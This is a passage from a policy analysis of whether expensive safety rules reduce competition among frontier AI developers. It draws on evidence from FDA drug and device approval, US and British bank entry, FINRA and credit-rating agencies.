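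A fixed compliance cost favors large companies, but the cost of a delay scales with revenue. On the same assumptions, a 30-day delay costs any company 0.8% of its annual revenue, or about $0.5 million for one that earns $65 million. But a startup with nothing on sale yet has no revenue to cover its expenses while it waits. If it spends $20 million a month, it must raise another $20 million to get through a 30-day review, and investors may not want to provide it before they know whether the regulator will approve the model.

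A regulator's refusal to approve a model costs the developer more than any delay. A developer that spends $1 billion on training and faces a 5% chance that the regulator permanently blocks the model has an expected loss of $50 million. A company with several other products can absorb the full $1 billion loss, but a company that has put all its money into one model would probably go out of business.

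### Compliance work that AI could do

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will lower many of these costs. Their argument applies to work people do on a computer. AI agents should be able to attack other models to find weaknesses, run standard safety tests, watch for incidents, and write the reports that regulators require. Some frontier developers already automate part of the attack testing. If agents do this work more cheaply than compliance staff, the same rule will cost less each year.

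The timing of rules therefore matters, because regulating before the tools exist imposes the high cost. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until AI can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a bill that fines anyone who exports a model's weights without permission if the model makes it much easier for a beginner to engineer a pathogen. Testing a model for this currently takes human experts a lot of work, which a large company can manage but a small one may not.

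Under their sample clause, the bill would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test exists. The test must wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It must also be available to every covered company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model. Unlike an exemption for small companies, this price cap would limit the cost of testing for every company the bill covers.

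The main objection, which O'Keefe and Frazier raise themselves, is that dangerous models may arrive before the automated test does, leaving the law without effect when people need it. They also warn that someone could use the test to train a model to be better at making pathogens, and that officials would find it hard to measure how much money a tool saves. If only a few vendors sold approved tools, they could charge high prices and keep much of the savings. The $10,000 limit addresses the price, but it may also mean that nobody offers the test, in which case the rule would never take effect.

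Automation would not remove every compliance cost. An AI agent cannot guard a data center, and some attack testing needs people because the developer wants to know what people will try. Automation also cannot shorten a waiting period set by law, such as O'Keefe and Frazier's example of a rule that developers must wait six months before distributing the weights of their most advanced models. Automation would therefore mostly cut staff costs, which burden small companies, and would leave the costs of physical security and waiting, which are probably the largest for a frontier developer.

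### Which developers could leave

The cost of paperwork, testing and audits could not plausibly drive a frontier developer out of the market, even if it is thirty times the published estimates. It could close a small company that sells one high-risk product and has no quality management system. Such a company does not compete with frontier developers, so its closure would not ease the race among them.

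A 30-day review is expensive for a frontier developer, but it probably wouldn't put the company out of business, since it costs less than 1% of a year's revenue. A review with no fixed end, or one that lets the regulator refuse approval, could threaten the business, mainly if the company has a single model and little cash.

Strict security for model weights is the requirement most likely to drive out a serious competitor. If it costs $200 million, it takes 1% of the research budget of a company that spends $20 billion a year on research, but a fifth of the budget of one that spends $1 billion. If the smaller company already trails the leaders by a few months, that expense may leave it too far behind to catch up. Losing such competitors could change how hard the leaders race.

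## What did drug approval rules do to the number of drug makers?

The United States has required government approval for every new drug since 1962, so its drug industry offers decades of evidence on whether expensive safety requirements reduce the number of companies in an industry. In the ten years after the rule began, the number of companies introducing new drugs fell by more than half, and research at small companies suffered most. Starting in the 1980s, however, thousands of small companies entered the industry under the same rule.

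### What the 1962 law added

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed new drugs for safety since 1938, under a law Congress passed after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned 107 people (Meadows 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). A company had to show that its drug was safe, but according to the FDA, the company could start selling it if the agency did not act within 60 days.

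In 1962, newspapers reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept thalidomide off the American market. Doctors had linked the sleeping pill to thousands of birth defects in Western Europe. That October, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required a company to submit animal test results and a plan for human trials before giving a drug to anyone. The company then had to prove in well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and could not sell it until the FDA approved it.

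Drug development soon became slower, riskier and more expensive. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, report that the average FDA review grew from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. In the 1950s, about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, but by the early 1970s fewer than one in ten did. One estimate they cite puts the cost of developing a new drug at $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972, and much of this cost is fixed.

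### How much of the slowdown the law caused

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the amendments in 1973. From 1951 to 1962, an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before) reached the American market each year. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.

To estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments, Peltzman assumed that companies develop more drugs when demand grows. His measures of demand included the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962, used it to predict the number of new drugs after 1962, and attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

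As Grabowski and colleagues point out, the weakness of this design is that the shortfall includes the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time. Companies may have used up the easiest discoveries during the 1950s. The thalidomide disaster may have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious, whatever the law required. Advances in pharmacology also led to more thorough and expensive safety tests, some of which companies might have run even if the law hadn't required them.

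New drugs' share of total drug sales fell from 20% in 1957–61 to 5.5% in 1967–71, slightly more steeply than the number of new drugs. This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's initial reply that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. Peltzman also looked at ratings by experts, who classed fewer than 10% of new drugs as ineffective both before and after the law.

The FDA later argued, more convincingly, that fewer new drugs were also appearing in England, France and Germany, where the rules were less strict, so perhaps drug research was getting harder everywhere. Grabowski and colleagues tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, which began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963 but did not require proof that they worked until 1971. For each country, the researchers divided the number of new drugs discovered and introduced there by earlier research spending. Between 1960–61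 and 1966–70, this measure of research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain.

They assumed that regulation had caused none of the British decline and that American productivity would otherwise have fallen at the same rate. On those assumptions, the amendments alone multiplied the cost of a new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. This estimate is more credible than Peltzman's, though it rests on only two years of British data from before 1962. It may also be too low, because British companies that hoped to sell in America had to satisfy the FDA too. After Britain began to require proof of efficacy in 1971, its productivity fell faster than America's.

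### Fewer companies with anything new to sell

In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon (1977) counted the companies that introduced the new drugs and measured each drug's importance by its sales in its first three years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
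| Four largest companies' share of new-drug sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The fall from 51 companies to 23 exaggerates the disadvantage of being small. With 76 new drugs instead of 233, fewer companies would have one even if research were equally hard for all of them. The four largest companies' share is better evidence. It nearly doubled for new drugs but hardly changed for all drugs, although a few very successful products could have caused part of the increase.

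The other 28 companies did not necessarily close, since a drug maker can stay in business for years by selling its old products. The law therefore reduced the number of companies competing to introduce new drugs long before it could have similarly reduced the number selling drugs. The number introducing new drugs is more relevant to a question about racing.

The largest companies' share also did not rise until at least five years after the law passed. Many drugs were already in development in 1962, and reviews kept getting longer until 1967. Someone who studied the industry in 1965 would have found fewer new drugs but no sign that the largest companies' share was growing.

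Large companies could also move work abroad. Of the American discoveries that reached Britain in 1960–62, about a tenth reached the United States later than Britain or not at all. By 1972–74 that share was nearly two thirds. A company that sold a drug in Britain first could earn money and learn about its effects while the FDA was still reviewing it. But American law banned exporting unapproved drugs, so companies had to make them in foreign plants. Each of the eight leading innovators had plants in at least eight foreign countries, which few small companies could match.

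### The companies that gained

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, tested whether FDA rules protected large drug companies from competition. Thomas grouped American drug companies by research spending and estimated the effect of regulation on each group, again using British productivity trends to account for changes unrelated to the FDA. Smaller companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and their sales rose because they faced less competition. The increase in sales more than offset the loss in research productivity, so the rules apparently left the largest companies better off.

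Suppose that over a decade, one large company introduces ten drugs and a group of small companies introduces another ten. Buyers spend $2 billion on the 20 drugs, or $100 million on each. A new rule then makes research harder, so the large company introduces eight drugs and the small companies only two. If buyers spend $1.5 billion on these ten drugs, each drug earns $150 million. The large company's sales rise from $1 billion to $1.2 billion even though its research has become less productive, while the small companies' sales fall from $1 billion to $300 million.

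Salop and Scheffman described this kind of gain in theory, and it does not require any competitor to close. Thomas's method has the same limitation as the earlier comparison with Britain, because American rules affected British companies too. That effect would tend to hide some of the damage from regulation, so it is unlikely to explain why small American companies did so much worse than large ones.

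### Small companies return

The cost of approval alone did not determine the number of drug companies. *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (Danzon and Keuffel, 2014) cites estimates that the cost of developing an approved drug rose from $138 million in the 1970s to $802 million in the 1990s, including the cost of failed drugs and of tying up capital for years. Yet it also reports that thousands of small companies had entered the industry over the previous two decades. It concludes that Sutton's model, in which companies' own spending on research or advertising keeps newcomers out, does not fit the drug industry.

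Most of these companies did only part of what a traditional drug maker does. Many were biotechnology companies that specialized in discovering drugs and in early research, according to *Consolidation and Competition* (Kettler 2001). Such a company typically patents a compound, tests it in animals and perhaps in a few patients, and then licenses it to a large company. The large company pays some money upfront, more if the drug passes later trials, and a share of any sales. It also usually runs the big trials, deals with the FDA and sells the drug.

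Suppose that discovery and early tests cost $50 million and the later trials $500 million. A small company that licenses its drug to a large one before the later trials has to raise only the $50 million. It still bears part of the cost of those trials, because a large company that expects to spend $500 million on them will pay less for the license. But the small company does not have to raise that money, and a lack of cash often keeps small companies out.

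Contract research organizations, which run trials for other companies, made entry easier still. A company that tests one drug every five years doesn't need a permanent trials department if it can hire a contractor when necessary. Contract sales organizations did the same for marketing. Kettler describes many new companies of both kinds, some operating worldwide.

At the same time, large drug companies were merging across borders. The industry gained many companies that could discover a drug and may have lost some that could bring one to market. Approval rules probably encouraged this division of labor, but they were not the only reason new companies entered, since genetic engineering and venture capital would have brought some in anyway.

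The government also reduced some costs directly. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical tests of drugs for rare diseases, along with seven years of protection from similar drugs for the same condition. By 1998, the number of drugs for rare diseases had risen to more than five times its 1979 level, while the number of other drugs had less than doubled. However, Danzon and Keuffel warn that some of the rare-disease drugs were mass-market drugs that companies had first registered for a narrow use.

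Fee waivers probably helped small drug companies less than the faster reviews that the fees paid for. Since the early 1990s, drug companies have paid fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and a small company can usually get a waiver for its first application. In the 2013 fiscal year, the fee for an application with new clinical data was $1,958,800, less than 0.2% of the $1.2 billion or more that it cost to develop a drug by then. Meadows reports that the FDA increased its review staff by 60% and aimed to finish reviews within ten months by 2002, which shortened the time a company had to survive without revenue from its drug.

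### A cheaper test for copies

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 created a cheaper route to approval for generic drugs, copies that other companies may sell once a patent has expired. A generic maker has to show that its drug contains the same active ingredient as the original and that the same amount reaches the bloodstream over the same time, but it does not have to repeat the original company's clinical trials. It can also start work on the drug before the patent expires. The first company to challenge a patent successfully gets 180 days as the only approved generic seller.

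The original manufacturers received up to five extra years of patent protection to make up for time lost in trials and review. Even so, generics' share of American prescriptions rose from 19% in 1984 to 80% in 2011, though they were so cheap that they accounted for only 27% of spending. Danzon and Keuffel also credit state laws that let pharmacists substitute generics, and insurers that rewarded them for it.

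Congress kept the safety standard for generic drugs but stopped making generic makers pay for information that already existed. If a compound is safe and effective when one company makes it, an equivalent version from another company should be too. A second set of trials would add little information and would make it harder for generic makers to enter the market.

Generic drug makers have paid their own user fees since 2012. At first, a plant making finished drugs paid the same annual fee regardless of how much it produced, so the fee was most burdensome for a company with one plant and a few cheap products. When Congress renewed the fees in 2017, it tied the main annual charge to the number of approved drugs a company owned. A company with five or fewer now pays a tenth of the full rate.

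*Peltzman Revisited*, an economic study of the costs of FDA regulation, finds that significantly more companies entered after the 2017 renewal and that prices fell. The renewal also changed how the FDA handled applications, so the lower fees may explain only part of these changes. There seems to be no good estimate of how many small generic makers left the market because of the original fees. The study also finds that easier entry for generics discourages the development of new drugs, because the original company earns less once generics are sold, but that the benefits of competition outweigh this loss.

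### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most makers of Class I devices only have to register their facilities. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need full approval based on clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies in which the FDA's requirements cost an average of $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device.

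In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first company's application in a new category of medical device takes 7.2 months, or 34%, longer than those of the companies that follow. That delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. A device's technical novelty has little effect on the delay, and whether the FDA has published clear guidelines for that type of device matters more. In an earlier version of the study, Stern (2014) found that such guidelines cut later companies' approval times by about 40%.

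The first company therefore pays for the regulator's learning, and its competitors benefit. Companies with little money tend to avoid going first. Their share among first entrants was 25% to 52% lower than among the companies that came next. Strict approval of devices may leave small companies in the market but lead them to enter after others.

Rogers examined what happened when the FDA moved established types of device to a less strictly regulated class. The study compares each type with similar types that were not moved, to separate the effect of the change from general trends in the industry. Twelve types, including soft contact lenses, moved from Class III to Class II on the FDA's own initiative. The number of companies submitting their first device rose by 600%, but from a base of one per decade for each type, so the increase was about six more companies per decade. Existing device makers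 also entered these categories.

When devices moved from Class II to Class I, the number of new companies filing patents rose by 72%. Prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%.

Lack of experience with the FDA was a separate barrier. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, submissions from the least experienced companies rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. The two groups again started from different levels, but company size and FDA experience were unrelated in Rogers's data, so the difference doesn't just reflect small companies having less money. Companies that have been through approval several times know how to do it, and newcomers can't easily buy that knowledge.

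The effects on safety are harder to interpret. Rogers finds no statistically significant change in serious injuries after moves from Class III to Class II, though the preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalizations. After moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers argues that once FDA rules no longer applied, companies could not defend themselves in court by showing that they had followed them, so injured patients could sue more easily and manufacturers took more care. Consistent with this, large companies improved more than small ones, which can escape large damages by going bankrupt. Safety did not improve after a change in 2015, when companies had no such legal protection to lose.

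Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, questioned the injury data in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which responded to an earlier draft. He pointed out that the FDA's database began to include more kinds of reports during the 1990s, when many of the moves to Class I took place. Comparisons from before the change may therefore be a poor guide to what would have happened afterwards. Rogers's current version adjusts for how often doctors used some of the devices and finds the same pattern, but the adjustment does not fully solve the problem.

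These devices were also safer than others in their class, which is why the FDA moved them. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II is unlikely to make it less safe once the type has been around for about 30 years, or 63 years for a move from Class II to Class I. For newer and riskier devices, strict testing may be worth the loss of competitors. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American device rules with looser European ones and found that American patients and doctors learned valuable information from the additional tests. In their model, American policy was close to the best balance between the value of that information and the harm from delayed entry.

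### Which lessons carry over to AI

Drug and device regulation provides good evidence that an approval rule can weaken small competitors and that large companies can profit from this, but much less evidence about racing. Rogers comes closest to testing it, since more companies entered while safety stayed about the same or improved. But the FDA had relaxed the rules at the same time, and where safety improved, companies' legal liability had also increased. The study therefore cannot show how extra competition affects safety when the minimum safety requirements stay the same.

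AI developers probably have more in common with device makers than with drug companies. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* quotes Stern's observation that drugs are fairly similar products that have been regulated for decades, while devices vary much more and have a shorter regulatory history. AI models change quickly, and regulators have almost no experience of approving them. The first developer to submit a model with a new dangerous capability could face a long delay while officials work out how to test it. Clear testing guidelines would then help small developers without lowering the minimum safety standard.

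The FDA approves one product at a time, and proposals for approving AI models before release would work the same way. But an approved drug can earn money for a decade or more, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. A frontier developer would therefore have to pay for approval again with each new model and would have less time to recover the cost. Some requirements, such as protecting model weights, also apply to the whole company, so a developer would face them even if it released only one model.

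The shortcut for generic drugs would be hard to apply to AI. A company offering an exact copy of an open-weight model could perhaps rely on the original developer's tests. But further training might remove safeguards or add abilities, and the old results might no longer hold.

Small biotechnology companies also depend on patents. A company can show its compound to a large drug maker because the patent stops the drug maker from copying it. An AI startup with a better training method has weaker protection. It may have to keep the method secret, which makes it hard to sell, and a competitor may find the same method independently. Even if licensing worked well in AI, it would not necessarily increase the number of companies competing to develop frontier models. A startup that sells its discoveries to a frontier developer is a supplier, so the developer does not have to worry that the startup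 will release a model first.

Finally, a badly tested drug mostly harms the people who take it, although some antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria, and thalidomide harmed children whose mothers had taken it. Buyers' caution and the threat of lawsuits generally help restrain drug companies. If an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have used the model, and its developer might be unable to pay for the damage. Neither restraint would work as well, so competition could weaken safety more in AI than it has in medicine.

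## What did financial rules do to the number of banks and brokers?

*Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) reports that an average of more than 130 new banks a year opened in the United States from 1976 to 2009. From 2010 to 2015, only four opened in total. Many people blamed the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 to tighten bank regulation after the financial crisis. Regulation probably kept some new banks out, but interest rates had fallen almost to zero at about the same time, and nobody has cleanly separated the two causes.

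### Fewer openings, not more closures

McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that the number of American commercial banks fell by 14% from 2007 to 2013. Despite the crisis, banks failed or merged at about the same rate as before. About two thirds of the decline came from a lack of new banks. McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), in *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession*, describe a simulation in which new banks keep opening at a more typical rate and the country loses 269 banks over those years instead of the actual 836.

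The free-entry model predicts this pattern for an expensive new rule, which keeps out newcomers before it removes companies that have already sunk their costs. A recession could produce the same pattern, but new banks had always started opening again after earlier recessions.

The number of banks had been falling for much longer. From 1960 to 1980 the United States had between 12,000 and 13,000 independent banks, and by 2000 it had fewer than 7,000. McCord and colleagues attribute this to the removal of old laws that stopped banks from opening branches in other states, or in some places elsewhere in the same state. Those laws had protected thousands of small local banks from larger ones. The largest fall in the number of American banks therefore came after rules were removed.

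Interest in starting banks had also dropped sharply before Dodd-Frank passed in 2010. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) licenses national banks, while states license the others. The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) lists 138 applications in 1998 but only 32 in 2002. Applications rose to 57 in 2006, then fell to one in 2011 and none in 2012, so the OCC could hardly have rejected many banks in those last two years.

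### How much of the collapse did regulation cause?

Adams and Gramlich built a model that predicts how many new banks will open in each American county each year. It uses the county's population, income, unemployment and credit records, along with the federal funds rate, a short-term interest rate that the Federal Reserve controls. It also includes a variable for each major change in banking law, the last of which takes effect in 2010. The researchers could then predict how many banks would open under one year's economy and another year's regulation.

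| New banks per year | Without the 2010 switch | With the 2010 switch |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of 2006 | 136 | 9 |
| Economy of 2013 | 34 | about 2 |

The weaker economy alone reduces the number of new banks by 75%, from 136 to 34, and the 2010 switch alone by 94%, to nine. These percentages add up to more than 100 because both obstacles can deter the same founder. The bottom-right figure is a rough calculation that treats the obstacles as independent. If a quarter of founders would go ahead despite the economy, and 6% of those would also go ahead despite whatever changed in 2010, about two banks remain.

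The switch captures everything that changed around 2010, so the 94% does not isolate the effect of regulation. For example, investors may have become more afraid of banking after the crisis. Adams and Gramlich conclude that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any new regulation, and that regulation alone could have caused between 0% and 93% of it. In most other versions of their model, the 75% figure is between 61% and 86%.

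Low interest rates hurt new banks more than old ones. A new bank has no loans left over from years when rates were higher, and it keeps over a fifth of its assets in funds that earn roughly the federal funds rate. Existing banks almost stopped expanding into new areas at the same time, and rules that applied only to new banks cannot explain that. In one such rule, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, extended closer supervision of new banks from three years to seven in 2009.

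McCord and colleagues doubt that the economy explains so much. They point out that the model, taken literally, predicts almost no new banks even if the economy recovers fully. Banks also earned more from interest, relative to their size, than they had after the 1981–82 recession, when many more new banks opened.

Later events support their doubts. The Federal Reserve had raised its target rate to between 5.25% and 5.5% by July 2023, but only nine new banks opened that year, according to *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026). Low rates may explain the first years of the collapse, but they cannot explain why it continued after rates rose.

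Jones and colleagues mainly blame technology. Online banking lets an established bank serve a town without opening a branch there, which leaves less room for a new local bank. Using national data from 1960 to 2023, they estimate that a typical increase (one standard deviation) in the economy's spending on information technology means 88 fewer new banks in an average year. A typical increase in the capital that new banks start with means 57 fewer, and a typical increase in the number of pages of federal regulations means 34 fewer.

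This evidence is weaker than it looks. Spending on technology has risen for decades, so its estimated effect may include the effects of anything else that rose steadily. The page count covers regulation of the whole economy, not just banking. Starting capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything, also partly reflects regulation. Regulators must approve a bank's plans, and they demand more capital when they are being strict. If capital counts as regulation, the gap between regulation and technology mostly disappears.

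### What compliance costs banks of different sizes

The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016), by Dahl, Meyer and Neely, uses a survey in which 469 small and medium-sized banks estimated what they spent on compliance in 2014. Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800, or 8.7% of their noninterest expenses (costs such as salaries and computers). Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1.8 million, or 2.9%.

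These averages imply that the larger banks had about 33 times the expenses of the smallest but spent only 11 times as much on compliance. Compliance costs are therefore partly fixed. Supervisors tended to rate the larger banks' management higher, so these banks did not save money by complying badly.

Later surveys found the same pattern, though the gap was sometimes smaller. CSBS, the association of state bank regulators, runs the survey. Its *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* gives averages for 2014 to 2016 of nearly 10% for the smallest banks and just over 5% for the largest. CSBS's chief economist, Siems, examined ten years of answers in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (2025). The smallest quarter of banks attributed 11% to 15.5% of staff costs to compliance, compared with 5.6% to 9.6% for the largest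 quarter.

Bankers may exaggerate these costs in the hope of lighter regulation, and only about one bank in ten answers the survey. The survey also leaves out people who decided not to open a bank, the group that matters most for entry. A higher share of expenses does not show that compliance costs deterred them. For a very small bank, $163,800 a year is a real burden, but Adams and Gramlich report that a founder needs $3 million of starting capital in Georgia and perhaps over $30 million in New York City.

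Compliance costs may do more to encourage mergers. The trade magazine Banking Exchange reports that 85% of bankers in one year's survey said regulatory costs were important when they considered offers to buy their bank. That figure does not show how many would have refused to sell if compliance had cost less.

### Staying below the line

Many American banking rules apply only to banks above a certain size. Under Dodd-Frank, a bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run annual stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe recession. It also came under a new consumer regulator, and the law capped the fees it could charge shops for debit card payments. At $50 billion, the Federal Reserve imposed stricter rules on capital and ready cash, and required the bank to plan for its own bankruptcy.

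Suppose that crossing the $10 billion asset line costs a bank $20 million a year, and that it earns 1% a year on its assets. A bank that grows from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion earns $2 million more a year but pays $20 million more in costs. It would have to reach $11.9 billion to break even. The bank has reason either to stay below the line or to grow well past it by buying another bank.

Banks seem to have responded to size thresholds both by slowing their growth to stay below them and by buying other banks to get past them. Siems cites research showing that banks near a threshold grow more slowly than those well below or above it. Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, in *Bright Lines*, compared banks approaching $10 billion in assets with similar banks before Dodd-Frank. Those approaching the new threshold were more likely to buy another bank, paid more for it and chose larger targets. The threshold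 was meant to spare smaller banks, but it led some of them to merge.

Economists can also estimate compliance costs without asking bankers, by looking at how many banks stay just below a threshold. A bank that stops growing at $9.9 billion gives up the profit from further growth, so it must expect the rules to cost more than that. The higher the cost, the more banks should hold back. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) used this reasoning to estimate the cost of Dodd-Frank and found it substantial, but significantly lower than banks themselves reported. This is a good reason to be cautious about surveys of compliance costs in any industry, including AI.

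A threshold set in dollars also applies to more banks over time. Marsh and Jacobs, of the Kansas City Fed, find that banks grew mainly through mergers before the COVID-19 pandemic, but inflation has played a greater role since. A bank can therefore cross the threshold without growing in real terms, just as cheaper computing will bring smaller AI developers under California's SB 53.

In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules from $100 billion. Most of the rules that began at $10 billion stayed, but the stress tests no longer applied at that size. Banking Exchange reported that bankers expected the change to set off acquisitions by larger regional banks. Banks also clustered near the new thresholds. In early 2025, five banks were within $50 billion of the $250 billion threshold and another six were just below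 $100 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

The higher threshold also reduced safety. Silicon Valley Bank had about $57 billion in assets at the end of 2018, enough to face the stricter rules under the old law. It grew to more than $200 billion and collapsed in March 2023. In its own review that year, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that looser rules and less assertive supervision had contributed.

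### What happened when regulators made entry easier

Britain is a useful comparison because its interest rates were also close to zero. In March 2013, British regulators cut the minimum starting capital for some small banks from €5 million to about £1 million and reduced other requirements for new banks. They also let founders get a restricted licence first and then take up to a year to raise money, hire staff and build computer systems. Previously, founders had to pay for much of this without knowing whether the regulator would approve the bank.

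Roughly two dozen new banks received licences over the next seven years or so, including the app-based banks Monzo and Starling. In the mid-2010s Britain licensed several new banks a year, while the much larger United States licensed almost none. This suggests that low interest rates alone did not keep new banks out, and that the licensing process matters. But British founders also benefited from smartphones and from a government that wanted more competition, so the reform was not the only cause of the increase.

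The new banks remained small, and a few large banks still held most current accounts. The regulator warned in 2020 that new banks often underestimated what they needed to become established. Cheaper entry increased the number of banks much more than it reduced concentration.

American regulators have recently tried something similar. In August 2026 the FDIC introduced a process that gives suitable applicants a provisional answer within 120 days, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Receives 40 New Bank Applications in 18 Months* (2026). The same article reports that the OCC had received 40 new bank applications in 18 months, compared with 48 in the previous 14 years. Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026) reports that by November the OCC had approved 28 in two years.

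Many of these are not traditional banks, however. *OCC's Gould defends charter approvals for crypto activity* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that 23 of the 40 applications involved digital assets, the subject of a new law Congress passed in 2025. The boom therefore reflects new business opportunities as well as a friendlier regulator. Openings remain rare. *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens* (Reosti, 2026) reports that the bank, which opened in September, was only the seventh new one of 2026. *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back* (Sanneh, 2026) cites research suggesting that even a sharp cut in regulation will not return applications to their pre-crisis level.

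### Does competition make banks take more risks?

For more than three decades, economists have studied whether competition makes banks less careful, so banking offers closer evidence on racing than the drug industry does. A bank that takes more risk is not necessarily racing, but economists are asking a similar question about banks, which is whether a company with fewer rivals takes more care.

In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley argued that banks take more risks when they face more competition. A bank licence is worth more when few other companies have one, and a bank that fails loses it. Suppose a bank expects future profits worth $100 million and considers a gamble with an even chance of gaining $60 million or going bankrupt. The expected gain is $30 million and the expected loss is $50 million, so the bank declines. If new competitors reduce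 its future profits to $40 million, the expected loss falls to $20 million and the gamble becomes attractive. Insured depositors will not object, because the government repays them if the bank fails.

Keeley tested this on large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, when states were letting in more competitors. Banks with a high market value relative to their assets, a sign of a valuable charter, held more capital. They also paid lower interest on large deposits that weren't fully insured, evidently because depositors thought these banks were safer. The results fit the argument, but good management may make banks both more valuable and more careful, regardless of competition.

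In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò pointed out that borrowers choose risks too. Suppose a company borrows $1 million. A safe project will return $1.15 million, while a risky one has a 95% chance of returning $1.155 million and otherwise returns nothing. If competition keeps the interest rate at 5%, the safe project leaves the company $100,000 and the risky one an average of $99,750, so it chooses the safe one. If a bank with little competition charges 14%, the safe project leaves $10,000 and the risky one an average of $14,250, so the company chooses the risky one and more loans go bad. In their model, banking therefore becomes riskier when there are fewer banks.

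David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo added in 2010 that higher interest rates also bring in more money from borrowers who repay, which helps a bank absorb losses. In their model, more competition can make banks safer when there are few of them and riskier when there are many.

Studies disagree about whether competition makes banks safer, even when they examine the same reforms. Several economists have studied the removal of American branching restrictions, since states acted at different times and could be compared. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found that loan losses fell after states allowed more branching, and Goetz (2018) found that competition made banks more stable. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017) found that competition reduced profits and increased risk. Zigraiova and Havranek (2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found almost no relationship between competition and stability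 on average, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Real effects in different places may cancel out in that average, but it gives little support to a general rule that having fewer banks makes banking safer.

Keeley's mechanism is easier to apply to AI than Boyd and De Nicolò's, which depends on borrowers. A developer with large future profits has more to lose from a disaster, but a safety floor reduces those profits. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz showed in 2000 that a capital requirement can affect a bank's caution in two opposite ways. It puts more of the owners' own money at risk, which encourages caution, but it also lowers the bank's future profits, which gives them less reason to protect its charter. An expensive safety floor could similarly weaken a developer's reasons for taking more care than the law requires, unless enough rivals left the market for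 its profits to recover.

### Brokers and their self-regulator

Some proposals for an AI standards body use the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Almost every American broker that deals with the public has to join.

FINRA had about 5,000 member companies when it began in 2007 and about 3,300 in 2023, a fall of a third. Its main predecessor had already been losing members, from about 5,500 in 2000. The decline sped up after 2007, but the financial crisis began at the same time, and many brokers later cut commissions on share trades to zero. There seems to be no good estimate of how many companies left because of FINRA's rules.

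The number of individual brokers fell much less, from about 670,000 to 630,000, so many people moved to larger companies instead of leaving the business. Some companies became investment advisers, which are regulated by the SEC or by states and do not have to join FINRA. These companies drop out of the count of FINRA members, although they may still serve the same customers. About nine in ten of the remaining members are small, which FINRA defines as having no more than 150 brokers, so compulsory membership has not limited the industry to large companies.

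### Three approved rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1975 the SEC began to let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings, but only if the ratings came from a "nationally recognized" agency. SEC staff gave this status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. A newcomer needed national recognition to get the status, but investors had little use for its ratings until it had the status.

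This barrier did not depend on compliance costs, because there was no published standard that a rich newcomer could pay to meet. Over the next 25 years the SEC recognized only four more agencies, and mergers brought all four into Fitch, so by 2000 there were again three.

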